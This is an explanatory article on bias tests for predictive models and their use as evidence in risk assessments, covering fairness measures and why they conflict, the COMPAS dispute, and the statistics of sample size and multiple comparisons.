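# Bias tests for model predictions and their use as evidence in risk assessments

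## What a bias test measures and what a risk assessment asks

A bias test compares a predictive model's results for different groups of people. The groups are usually defined by a protected characteristic, an attribute such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A tester might compare how often a hiring tool shortlists men and women, how often a fraud model wrongly flags citizens and immigrants, or how a résumé screener ranks two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A risk assessment is a broader, structured judgment about what harm a system could do, how likely and serious that harm is, and whether it is acceptable. Bias tests often supply part of the evidence for this judgment.

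Predictive models now help to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or release before trial. Testing for bias is older than these models. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the 1960s, when psychometricians studied whether educational tests fairly predicted performance at school or work. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered field experiments on how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters, according to the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*.

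### From a score to a decision

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person to produce a score, which estimates how likely the person is to have an outcome that is not yet known. For a lender, the facts include employment and credit history, and the outcome is repayment. A threshold can then turn the score into a decision. If a bank sets its threshold at 0.70, it lends to an applicant whose estimated chance of repaying is 0.72 and refuses one at 0.68. Often a person sees the score and makes the decision. A judge who sees a pretrial risk score can release the defendant, set bail or order supervision, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that researchers tend to reduce these options to release or detention.

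The threshold is a separate choice from the model, and it can change the size of a gap between groups. *Bias and Fairness*, by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, describes a project with room for 150 people. Among the 150 people with the highest scores, the share flagged in error differed widely by age and race. Among the top 1,000, the differences were smaller and accuracy was only slightly lower, so one option was to draw the 150 at random from that larger group.

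Once the true outcome is known, each prediction falls into one of four classes. A "positive" prediction means that the model predicts the outcome will occur, whether that outcome is good or bad. Who an error hurts depends on how the decision based on the prediction affects people.

| Result | Food aid (the model predicts need) | Fraud investigation (the model predicts fraud) |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | A family in need gets aid | Investigators open a case on someone who committed fraud |
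| False positive | A family without need gets aid, at the programme's expense | Investigators open a case on an innocent claimant |
| False negative | A family in need goes without | Someone who committed fraud escapes notice, at the programme's expense |
| True negative | A family without need gets no aid | Investigators leave an innocent claimant alone |

Based on this contrast, Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of looking first at false positives when a decision punishes people and at false negatives when it helps them. Many decisions don't fit neatly into either category. A hiring tool's false negative is a strong applicant who never gets an interview, and its false positive is a weak applicant who does. Hasan, Brown and colleagues consider the false positive serious too when the job is in engineering or medicine. Their paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, is based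 on their work assessing algorithms for clients.

Counting errors also leaves out how much harm each one does. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the usual evaluations treat all wrongly refused loans as equally harmful, although being refused a loan for an education will probably change a person's life more than being refused one for a holiday home.

### What a test needs

Every bias test needs access to the model or at least to its decisions. Outsiders usually have only inputs and outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, a guide to ways of assessing algorithms, lists several ways to collect them: fake user accounts, a program that sends a website repeated requests, and volunteers who share what the system shows them. An outsider often sees a decision without the score behind it, so they cannot tell an applicant who just missed the threshold from one who fell far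 short.

The tester also needs group labels, which record the group each person belongs to. People may report their own group, an official may record it, or an analyst may infer it from something like a name. Hasan and colleagues prefer self-reported labels because people usually know best who they are, but collecting them carries a privacy risk. The choice of groups matters as much as the quality of the labels. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of lawsuits that Black women lost because the treatment they challenged did not extend to white women or Black men. A test that compares women with men, and then Black people with white people, can likewise miss bias that affects only Black women.

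Comparing selection rates, the shares of each group that receive the favourable decision, requires only the decisions and each person's group. Comparing errors also requires outcome labels, the recorded results against which the tester checks predictions, such as a repaid loan or a confirmed fraud. These labels are harder to get, and they can differ from the outcomes that matter. For example, courts care about new crimes, but the data show only new arrests. If police watch one group more closely, arrests will overstate how much crime its members commit compared with other groups.

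Outcome labels are also missing for many people, because the decision determines whose outcome can be observed. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have missed a court date. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It largely disappears when a model automates a judgment that people can check directly, such as whether an online comment is harassment.

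Finally, the tester needs a rule that specifies which fairness measure to use and how large a gap counts as a problem. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) used data from the US National Institute of Justice to train models that forecast reoffending, then split the data repeatedly to estimate how far each fairness measure would vary by chance. The models showed statistically significant bias against Black people under several definitions of fairness, but no bias, or bias against white people, under others. A tester who picks the definition after seeing such results can report almost any verdict, so it is better to fix the rule in advance.

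### Unequal treatment, unequal results and the word "bias"

Many disputes over definitions stem from the difference between two complaints. The first, which US law calls disparate treatment, is that similar people received different decisions because of a protected characteristic. The second, called disparate impact, is that a process produced worse results for one group as a whole, even if the process looks neutral. A résumé screener could pass a test for disparate treatment and still fail one for disparate impact. For example, it could give identical scores to women and men with matching résumés but shortlist far fewer women, because it rewards unbroken employment and more women have taken career breaks.

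Deleting the protected characteristic from the data does not resolve either complaint, because other facts can reveal it. Hasan and colleagues give school names and hobbies on a résumé as examples of hidden stand-ins for race, sex or class.

Who counts as similar is also less obvious than it sounds. Suppose a company pays women less per hour than men in equivalent jobs, and its lawyers reply that the gap disappears after adjusting for performance reviews. *Testing discrimination in practice* uses this case to show that the adjustment raises the question of why the reviews differ by sex. If managers unfairly give women lower reviews, defining "similar" as having equal reviews hides that unfairness.

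In statistics, "bias" means a systematic distortion, as opposed to random error, which averages out. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) say that this meaning does not cover the full range of risks, and they add bias from institutions and bias in human judgment.

The arrest example shows how statistical bias differs from unfairness. Using arrests to measure crime introduces statistical bias if policing is uneven. Measuring crime perfectly would remove that bias, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the data would still reflect objectionable social conditions, including how the law defines crime. A model can therefore be accurate for every group and still lead to decisions that many people would call unfair.

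### The kinds of test

Tests differ in what the tester observes and what the tester changes. In the simplest design, the tester observes only decisions and group labels, and compares selection rates. With outcome labels as well, the tester can compare errors or run what economists call an outcome test, which compares how people fared after a favourable decision, for instance how often a bank's male and female borrowers default. In a regression analysis, the tester also observes the applicants' other characteristics and adjusts for them. In a paired-profile test, the tester changes a signal of group membership, such as a name, between otherwise identical applications. In a blinding experiment, the tester changes only what the decision-maker can see, as when a journal sends some papers to reviewers with the authors' names and others without. Each design detects only some kinds of unfairness,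 so *Testing discrimination in practice* cautions against treating a pass on any of them as a certificate of fairness.

### Tests, audits and risk assessments

People use the words "test", "audit" and "assessment" loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses "bias audit" for a narrow check of one hypothesis, such as whether a system's decisions differ by race, and "regulatory inspection" for an examination of whether the whole system, including the staff and procedures around it, follows a set of rules. Hasan and colleagues use "audit" only for an independent examination, done for the public or another outside body, that ends in a finding of compliant or non-compliant. So a document with "audit" in its title may be anything from a single comparison of rates to a full inspection.

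A risk assessment has a different job. The organisation that builds or commissions a system usually carries it out or hires someone to do so, preferably before the system goes into use, and it covers more than bias. The assessor works through questions like these:

- What could go wrong, and for whom?
- How likely is it?
- How severe would it be?
- Is the risk acceptable, given the benefits and the alternatives?
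- What would reduce it, and how much risk would remain?

Hasan and colleagues treat the first question as a separate stage. They read research and press reports, talk to users, developers and support staff, and list possible harms without ranking them, so that they don't discard any too early. Some harms on such a list will not show up in any comparison of groups. When US hospitals began matching trainee doctors to posts by algorithm in the 1950s, couples who wanted to live near each other had no accurate way to state their joint preferences. None of the standard tests would have detected this problem, because they examine people one at a time.

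In the second stage, the assessors trace each harm to the product feature that causes it and ask whether the product could do without that feature. They multiply the size of the harm by its likelihood, then do the same for the closest non-AI alternative. The result is a rough guide at best, since a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same score. The assessors also consider how the harm is distributed. If self-driving cars hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but the remaining collisions fell disproportionately on people of colour, they would still count that harm as significant.

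### A hiring example

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, define risk as the severity of possible consequences together with the uncertainty about them. They reviewed 21 measures from research on hiring algorithms and found that 20 describe the size of a disparity and only one can be read as a probability. That one gives the chance of recovering someone's group from supposedly neutral data, not the chance of harm. Of 28 sets of published results, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

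They then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified résumés for real job advertisements. The researchers had added names to the résumés to signal race and sex. For one model, GritLM, the team compared white men with Black men among the top 50 candidates by calculating the impact ratio, the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. The average was 0.763. Under the four-fifths rule, a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny. Individual rankings ranged from 0.042, where one group was almost absent from the list, to 1.0, where both groups were selected at the same rate.

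The ratio fell below 0.8 in about 55% of the rankings. With a lower cut-off of 0.666, which Wilson and colleagues derived from a test of statistical significance, the figure dropped to about 21%. Both figures came from the same data and model, using different definitions of a harmful gap. Allowing for sampling error as well, they put the chance of harm between 20% and 57%.

That range describes rankings in an experiment. An employer's assessor would still need to know how many applicants the tool will screen, whether a recruiter reviews the list, how much losing an interview harms the people who miss out, and whether the existing process does any better. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and call the knowledge behind their estimate weak because the experiment simplifies real hiring. They settle on "very high risk" because they judge the harm moderate and the uncertainty high.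 Finding out how employers use the rankings might change that rating, but running more résumés through GritLM would hardly affect it, since the average ratio is already precise to within about 0.005.

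## Fairness measures and why they conflict

The estimate for GritLM used only the impact ratio. A tester who also has outcome labels can calculate several other measures from the same decisions, and the results may differ on whether there is a gap, or even on which group is worse off. Some of these differences are mathematically unavoidable, because when two groups have different base rates, no realistic model can treat them equally on every common measure.

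### The measures

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to flag claimants for fraud investigations, and checks it on two groups of 1,000 people. The example is made up, with round numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, flagged (true positives, TP) | 300 | 150 |
| No fraud, flagged (false positives, FP) | 200 | 100 |
| Fraud, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 50 |
| No fraud, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 700 |

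The base rate of fraud is 40% in group A and 20% in the other group. Not being flagged is the favourable result because it avoids an investigation.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (FN + TN) / everyone | 50% | 75% | Statistical parity |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 75% | Equalized odds (with FPR) |
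| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 33.3% | 12.5% | Equalized odds (with TPR) |
| Precision (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.60 | 0.60 | Predictive parity |

The impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67, which is below the 0.8 minimum set by the four-fifths rule. Selection rates and impact ratios measure how a burden or benefit is distributed across groups. They don't use outcome labels, so investigating a fraudster counts the same as investigating an honest claimant.

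The true positive rate is the share of fraudsters the model catches. A gap in this rate between groups matters most when a flag brings help, as with food aid. The false positive rate tracks the harm to people who did nothing to warrant a flag. An honest claimant in group A is almost three times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, also defines a looser criterion called equal opportunity. It requires that people who merit the favourable result be equally likely to get it across groups. For a loan, those people are the applicants who would repay, and the tester compares true positive rates if "positive" means predicted repayment. In the fraud example they are the honest claimants, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. A reader therefore can't tell from a criterion's name which rate the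 tester compared.

Investigators can use precision to judge how much to trust a flag. If precision were lower for one group, a flag would be weaker evidence against that group's members, but staff might still treat all flags alike.

Calibration applies to the score before any threshold. For every score s, it requires

P(outcome | score = s, group A) = P(outcome | score = s, group B).

If scores aren't calibrated, a caseworker who sees the same score for two people should draw different conclusions depending on their group. Equal precision doesn't guarantee calibration. The flag itself can be treated as a score with two values. In both groups, 60% of flagged people committed fraud, but among unflagged people the share is 20% in group A and under 7% in group B, so the flag isn't calibrated. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that calibration doesn't guarantee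 equal precision either. If flagged people in one group score just above the threshold and those in the other score far above it, the flags will be right more often in the second group.

### Why the measures conflict

The false positive rate follows from the base rate and the other two measures. Take a group of N people with base rate p.

1. N × p people have the outcome, and the model flags a share TPR of them, which gives N × p × TPR true positives.
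2. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones. The number of false positives is therefore N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. N × (1 − p) people don't have the outcome. Dividing the false positives by this number gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.333 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.125 for group B. Only the base-rate term differs, so it accounts for the whole gap.

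Chouldechova used this identity to show that when base rates differ between groups, a model with equal precision cannot also have equal error rates. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if precision is 1, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups. People usually describe the second case as perfect prediction, but a model that misses some fraud can also have a precision of 1, as long as it never flags an honest person. The derivation doesn't depend on how the model works, so the limit applies equally to a caseworker who flags people by hand.

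The agency can still choose which equality to give up:

- It can keep the model as it is, with equal precision, equal true positive rates and unequal false positive rates.
- It can hold precision at 0.6 and cut group A's false positive rate to 12.5%. The true positive rate in group A would then have to fall from 75% to 28%.
- It can equalise both error rates and let precision differ. If group B had group A's error rates, the agency would flag 267 honest people there instead of 100, and precision would drop to 0.36.

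The last calculation equalises error rates by making the model worse for group B, without helping group A. An agency would look for a better method. Chouldechova thinks equal error rates may be preferable in some cases, and that using different thresholds for the groups is one way to get them. But two people with the same score can then receive different decisions because of their group, which is the basis of disparate treatment complaints.

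*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about scores that must meet three conditions at once. First, the score must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Second, people with the outcome must have the same average score in both groups. Third, people without the outcome must also have the same average score in both groups.

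The fraud example shows why this is so hard. Call the average score of honest claimants x and that of fraudsters y. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of fraudsters in it:

Group A: 600x + 400y = 400

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the model must give every honest claimant a score of 0 and every fraudster a score of 1. With equal base rates, the two equations would describe the same line, so there would be many other solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which would be useless for telling people apart.

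Equal selection rates conflict with the other criteria too. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between the shares of each group flagged equals the base-rate gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains that this difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A model whose TPR equals its FPR flags fraudsters and honest people at the same rate, so it is no better than flagging at random.

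Psychometricians found in the 1960s and 1970s that their definitions of a fair test could not all be satisfied at once, according to Smola and Smola (2026). Their paper, *The Pokémon Theorem*, also proves that whenever two groups' data differ at all, even if the base rates are equal, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria that compare group averages and still violate another criterion. Passing such a list therefore doesn't prove that a model is fair. However, the theorem counts every difference in the data as a possible violation, however trivial, so it doesn't show that a model which passes a well-chosen list is unfair in a way that matters.

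### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems drew wide attention because of an argument about a real score. COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, courts used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. It treated scores of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind these figures:

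| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.59 |

In May 2016, ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged as high risk. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected this conclusion, reporting that precision, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended, was about equal for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also defended the score, arguing that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

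The two sides divided the same errors by different totals. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants, which is 45% of the 1,795 who had no new arrest but 37% of the 2,174 who were flagged. It wrongly flagged 349 white defendants, which is 23% of those who had no new arrest but 41% of those who were flagged. The company divided by the number flagged, so by its measure the error rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

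It is easy to confuse which group each percentage is a share of. ProPublica did so in its reply to the company, where it described the 45% and 23% as shares of the higher-risk defendants. The correct figures for that group are 37% and 41%.

Both calculations could be correct because they measure different things. Precision helps a judge who sees a high score estimate how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend is concerned with the chance of getting a high score anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

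Later in 2016, four research groups working separately concluded that no score could satisfy both sides while arrest rates differed. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported their findings. The headline is a little too strong, since the identity makes some gap inevitable but not this particular one. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for both groups, at its overall levels for all defendants, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. So around 16 points of the actual 21-point gap follow from the base rates. The rest comes mainly from COMPAS having flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

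The defendants' recorded histories do not fully explain the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

Chouldechova also reinterpreted the scores so that error rates were equal for Black and white defendants. This widened the gap in precision between the groups, because precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

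The argument about race also drew attention away from a clearer calibration failure between men and women. According to ProPublica, 61% of men with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. The same rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version of the tool for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Whether approximate equality is enough

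The impossibility results concern exact equality, but few testers would object to a gap of one or two percentage points. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) therefore examined whether groups can come close to equality on all the measures at once. The study used a computer to list every combination of error rates and precision that the identity allows, in steps of one percentage point. Combinations that were exactly equal across groups existed only where base rates were equal. When the groups could differ by up to five points on each measure, many combinations existed as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

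The fraud example is right at that limit. If precision, TPR and FPR may each differ between the groups by up to five points, in whichever direction helps most, and precision stays at 0.60 in group A, the model can catch only about a quarter of the fraud there. To keep catching 75%, it would need a precision of about 0.82. Approximate fairness is therefore possible only if the agency builds a much better model or leaves most of the fraud undetected.

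This fits with a second theorem from Kleinberg and colleagues, which shows that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, a model can meet it only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. How far from perfect the predictions can be, or how far from equal the base rates, at a given tolerance depends on the case.

Bell and colleagues also looked at real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes. For each dataset, they asked whether any list of people could keep the gaps within their limits when 30% of the list had to be errors. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, lists of any length worked. For diabetes, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists containing 5% to 10% of the patients worked. For one Ukrainian school-leaving exam, where the base rates were 4% for girls and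 11% for boys, no list worked. When the outcome is rare, the percentage-point gap between base rates is therefore a poor guide to whether such a list exists.

Those experiments also favor the optimistic view, because the program that drew up the lists had access to everyone's outcome and could select exactly which errors to include, which a trained model cannot do. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites other tests, on 18 real datasets, in which many models were approximately fair by several conflicting measures. It concludes that the theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs.

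Smola and Smola give a minimum for the combined gaps between groups in a yes-or-no decision. The gap in selection rates plus the gap in TPR or FPR, whichever is larger, must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). If base rates differ by 20 points and the agency wants a model whose TPR exceeds its FPR by 60 points, the two gaps must add up to at least 12 points. With a base-rate gap of 5 points, the minimum is 3. A tester can calculate this before anyone builds a model, and can then see how much of a measured gap was avoidable, which may be most of it. On COMPAS data and two sets of income data, most of the methods Smola and Smola tested for removing group information from a model's inputs produced combined gaps far above the minimum.

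Another way to handle the conflict is to apply one fairness measure to the scores and another to the decisions based on them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who showed when a calibrated score can lead to decisions with equal error rates. This could suit a court that wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone and wants errors to be equally common in each group. The identity still holds, though, so the precision of the decisions will differ between groups.

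### Choosing the measure by the harm

If a model can't satisfy every measure, the obvious choice is the one that tracks the harm at stake. Suppose the agency suspends payments for 30 days whenever the model flags someone. Honest claimants then lose an average of 10 days' payments in group A and 3.75 in group B. Chouldechova's general rule is that, among people without the outcome, the gap in the average penalty equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the size of the penalty. Here that is 20.8 percentage points times 30 days, or 6.25 days. This figure is more useful to a risk assessor than a ratio because it includes the severity of the harm, but it assumes that staff act on every flag in the same way.

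An agency may need a different measure for the same predictions if it uses them differently. Suppose the outcome is needing help, and flagged families get a visit from a support worker. Being flagged is now the favourable result, the selection rates are 50% and 25%, and the impact ratio of 0.5 suggests that group B is disadvantaged. But in both groups, three quarters of the families in need get a visit. If the main concern is families in need not getting a visit, the relevant gap between the groups is zero.

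The rule of thumb from Rodolfa and colleagues about punitive and assistive decisions is based on this reasoning, which also applies to risk scores in courts. US federal probation officers use a risk score called the PCRA to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, so a high score can bring a benefit.

The literature offers broad recommendations about which fairness measures suit particular fields. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for jobs and university admissions, where law or policy may require them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Smola and Smola likewise suggest that hiring may call for equal selection rates, and the criminal courts for equal error rates. These are judgments about what each institution owes people, and they cannot be derived from the theorems. *Testing discrimination in practice* adds that choosing a measure requires moral reasoning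 and knowledge of the field, and should not be based on convenience.

Choosing a fairness measure based on the harm at stake narrows the options but often leaves more than one, because a single decision can harm several kinds of people. Errors in detention decisions, for example, can harm both defendants who are wrongly detained and victims of crimes committed by people who are wrongly released. Measuring benefits instead of errors doesn't avoid the problem. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) finds similar conflicts between measures of how much each group gains from a scarce resource, depending on what baseline the analyst compares the gains with.

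A sensible report would therefore state in advance the main harm and the fairness measure that matches it, then publish results for the other measures alongside it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) argues that reporting only one measure can hide the trade-off that practitioners need to see.

### Whether the base rates are right

The arguments above assume the base rates are correct, but these rates come from outcome labels, which may be wrong. The labels in the COMPAS data were based on arrests, which depend on policing as well as on crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offences are missing from arrest data.

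Errors like these can make a model look fair on one measure when it isn't. Suppose the agency detects all the fraud in group A but only five in six cases in group B, and the model is as likely to flag the undetected cases as the detected ones. Group B then has 240 fraudsters, of whom the model flags 180. The true positive rate is still 75%, but the actual precision is 0.72 instead of 0.60, and the actual false positive rate is 9.2% instead of 12.5%. The two groups therefore have equal precision only in the agency's records, and the gap between their false positive rates is larger than in those records.

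Mistakes in assembling the data can have a similar effect. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a significant error in the files that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. In general, if a dataset includes too many reoffenders, the base rate and precision will both be too high. The false positive rate need not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend.

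The identity holds for whatever labels the tester uses, so doubts about base rates don't refute it. They do weaken the defence that a gap merely reflects real differences between groups, because that defence needs evidence that the recorded differences are real. Making the base rates equal in the data doesn't provide that evidence. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites Sariola and colleagues (2026), who equalised base rates by resampling hiring data. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the team used data from an audit study instead.

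Decisions can also change base rates. If claimants learn that the agency rarely investigates people like them, more of them may risk a false claim. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* shows that when people adjust their behaviour to the rule, some rules can achieve both equal error rates and equal precision, even for groups that face quite different costs. This result is so far only theoretical. An agency that wanted to rely on it would need to know how claimants react to being flagged, which records from before the model was in use can't show.

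## How sample size, missing group labels and choice of test affect a result

Even with a suitable measure and accurate outcome labels, a bias test covers a limited number of people, so the measured gap between two groups reflects chance as well as the model's behaviour. If some group labels are guesses, the gap also reflects wrong guesses. Either problem can make a large disparity look acceptable or a trivial one look serious.

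### Separating a gap from chance

Suppose a screening tool shortlists 25 of 50 men and 19 of 50 women. The selection rates are 50% and 38%, so the impact ratio is 0.76, which is below the 0.8 limit in the four-fifths rule. One more woman on the shortlist would have raised it to 0.8. Testers usually judge whether chance could plausibly explain such a gap with a two-sample z-test:

1. Pool the groups. The tool shortlisted 44 of 100 people, or 44%.
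2. Calculate the standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary by chance if both groups had this rate: √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.099.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error: z = 0.12 / 0.099 = 1.2.
4. Compare z with 1.96. If men and women had the same underlying chance, z would fall outside ±1.96 in about 5% of samples. By convention, a gap beyond that limit is statistically significant.

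Here, if there were no underlying difference between the groups, about 23% of samples would still show a gap at least this large. This percentage is the p-value. People often mistake it for the probability that the tool is fair, which would also depend on what else the tester knows about it.

If the tool had shortlisted 250 of 500 men and 190 of 500 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.76, but the standard error would drop to 0.031 and z would rise to 3.8. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 7,500 samples.

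A confidence interval gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The standard error here uses each group's own rate and equals √(0.50 × 0.50/50 + 0.38 × 0.62/50), which is again about 0.099. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples.

| Selection rates | People per group | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
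|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 38% | 50 | 0.76 | 1.2 | −7 to 31 |
| 50% and 38% | 500 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 6 to 18 |
| 50% and 49% | 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

The last row has the highest z and the smallest gap. With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, including ones that few people would object to. But the tool in that row shortlists about 1,000 fewer women than it would if it selected them at the men's rate, and whether that is acceptable is not a statistical question. In US employment practice, investigators usually combine the four-fifths rule with a significance test to look for adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one group.

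### How many people a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power. For selection rates of 50% and 40%, the required sample is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. A gap half as large requires about four times as many people, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

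The same formula gives the detection floor, the smallest disparity that a test of a given size can reliably detect. With 50 people per group and a selection rate of 50% in one group, the floor is about 26 points. A test that small would miss a true gap of 12 points about three times in four. Experiments on language models also have detection floors, but researchers can often lower them by generating more cases.

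Intersectional groups, such as Black women over 50, often fall below these numbers. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40% takes about 7,700 applicants in total when the comparison group is the same size. Comparing the group with everyone else takes about 4,000, because the larger group's rate is more precise. Many employers will never have that many applicants for one job.

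A fixed limit on the gap does not adjust for these differences in precision. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that such limits cause false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose Size-Adaptive Fairness Testing, which compares a group's selection rate with that of everyone else.

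The tester first counts the people selected and not selected, both inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the tester runs a Wald test, a close relative of the z-test above. If any count is lower, the tester uses a Bayesian calculation instead. It starts from a flat prior, which treats every combination of the four proportions as equally likely, and updates it with the counts. The tester then draws many sets of proportions from the updated distribution, calculates the gap for each, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of those gaps. If that range excludes zero, the result is treated as a violation.

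The team's results on a US income dataset show why small groups need separate treatment. One intersectional group had only two members in the test data, and the model selected neither. The standard formula put the gap between −20.4 and −19.2 points, a range far too narrow for two people. The formula estimates a group's variability from its own selection rate, so a rate of 0% makes that estimate zero. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data, gave the same interval because the group's selection rate was 0% in every resample. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to 49 points. For a group of 1,522 people, all the methods roughly agreed.

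Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least nine refusals for the result to count. If it refuses 90%, a group needs at least 35 members even when all of them are refused, because 35 people picked at random would all be refused about 2.5% of the time. In a recruitment round that competitive, a group of 30 cannot produce a significant result, even if the tool refuses everyone in it.

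In very small groups, the method's results depend heavily on the prior. A prior derived from the training data narrowed the interval for the two-person group to between −24 and 1 points. In very large groups, the method flags trivial gaps because it tests for a difference of exactly zero. If a group is below the detection floor, an assessor can combine several years of data or use a paired-profile test, which doesn't depend on how many people apply.

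### False alarms across many comparisons

A tester who compares many groups is likely to find at least one statistically significant gap by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged groups on average:

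1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit equal to its rank, divided by the number of comparisons, times 0.05.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and flag every group up to that rank.

Suppose an audit of ten groups gives p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.041, with the other five above 0.05. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fourth p-value is the last one at or below its limit, so the tester flags the first four groups, including the one at 0.012, even though that value is above its own limit of 0.010. Without any correction the tester would flag five groups, and with the Bonferroni correction it would be only one.

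The basic guarantee assumes that the comparisons are independent, but results for women, Black people and Black women are linked because the groups overlap. Comparing every group with the same sample of white men also links the results. The procedure remains valid under some forms of dependence, but a tester has to check which form applies. Any correction also increases the smallest disparity the test can reliably detect, so adding dozens of groups to an audit for completeness makes a real problem in one of them harder to find.

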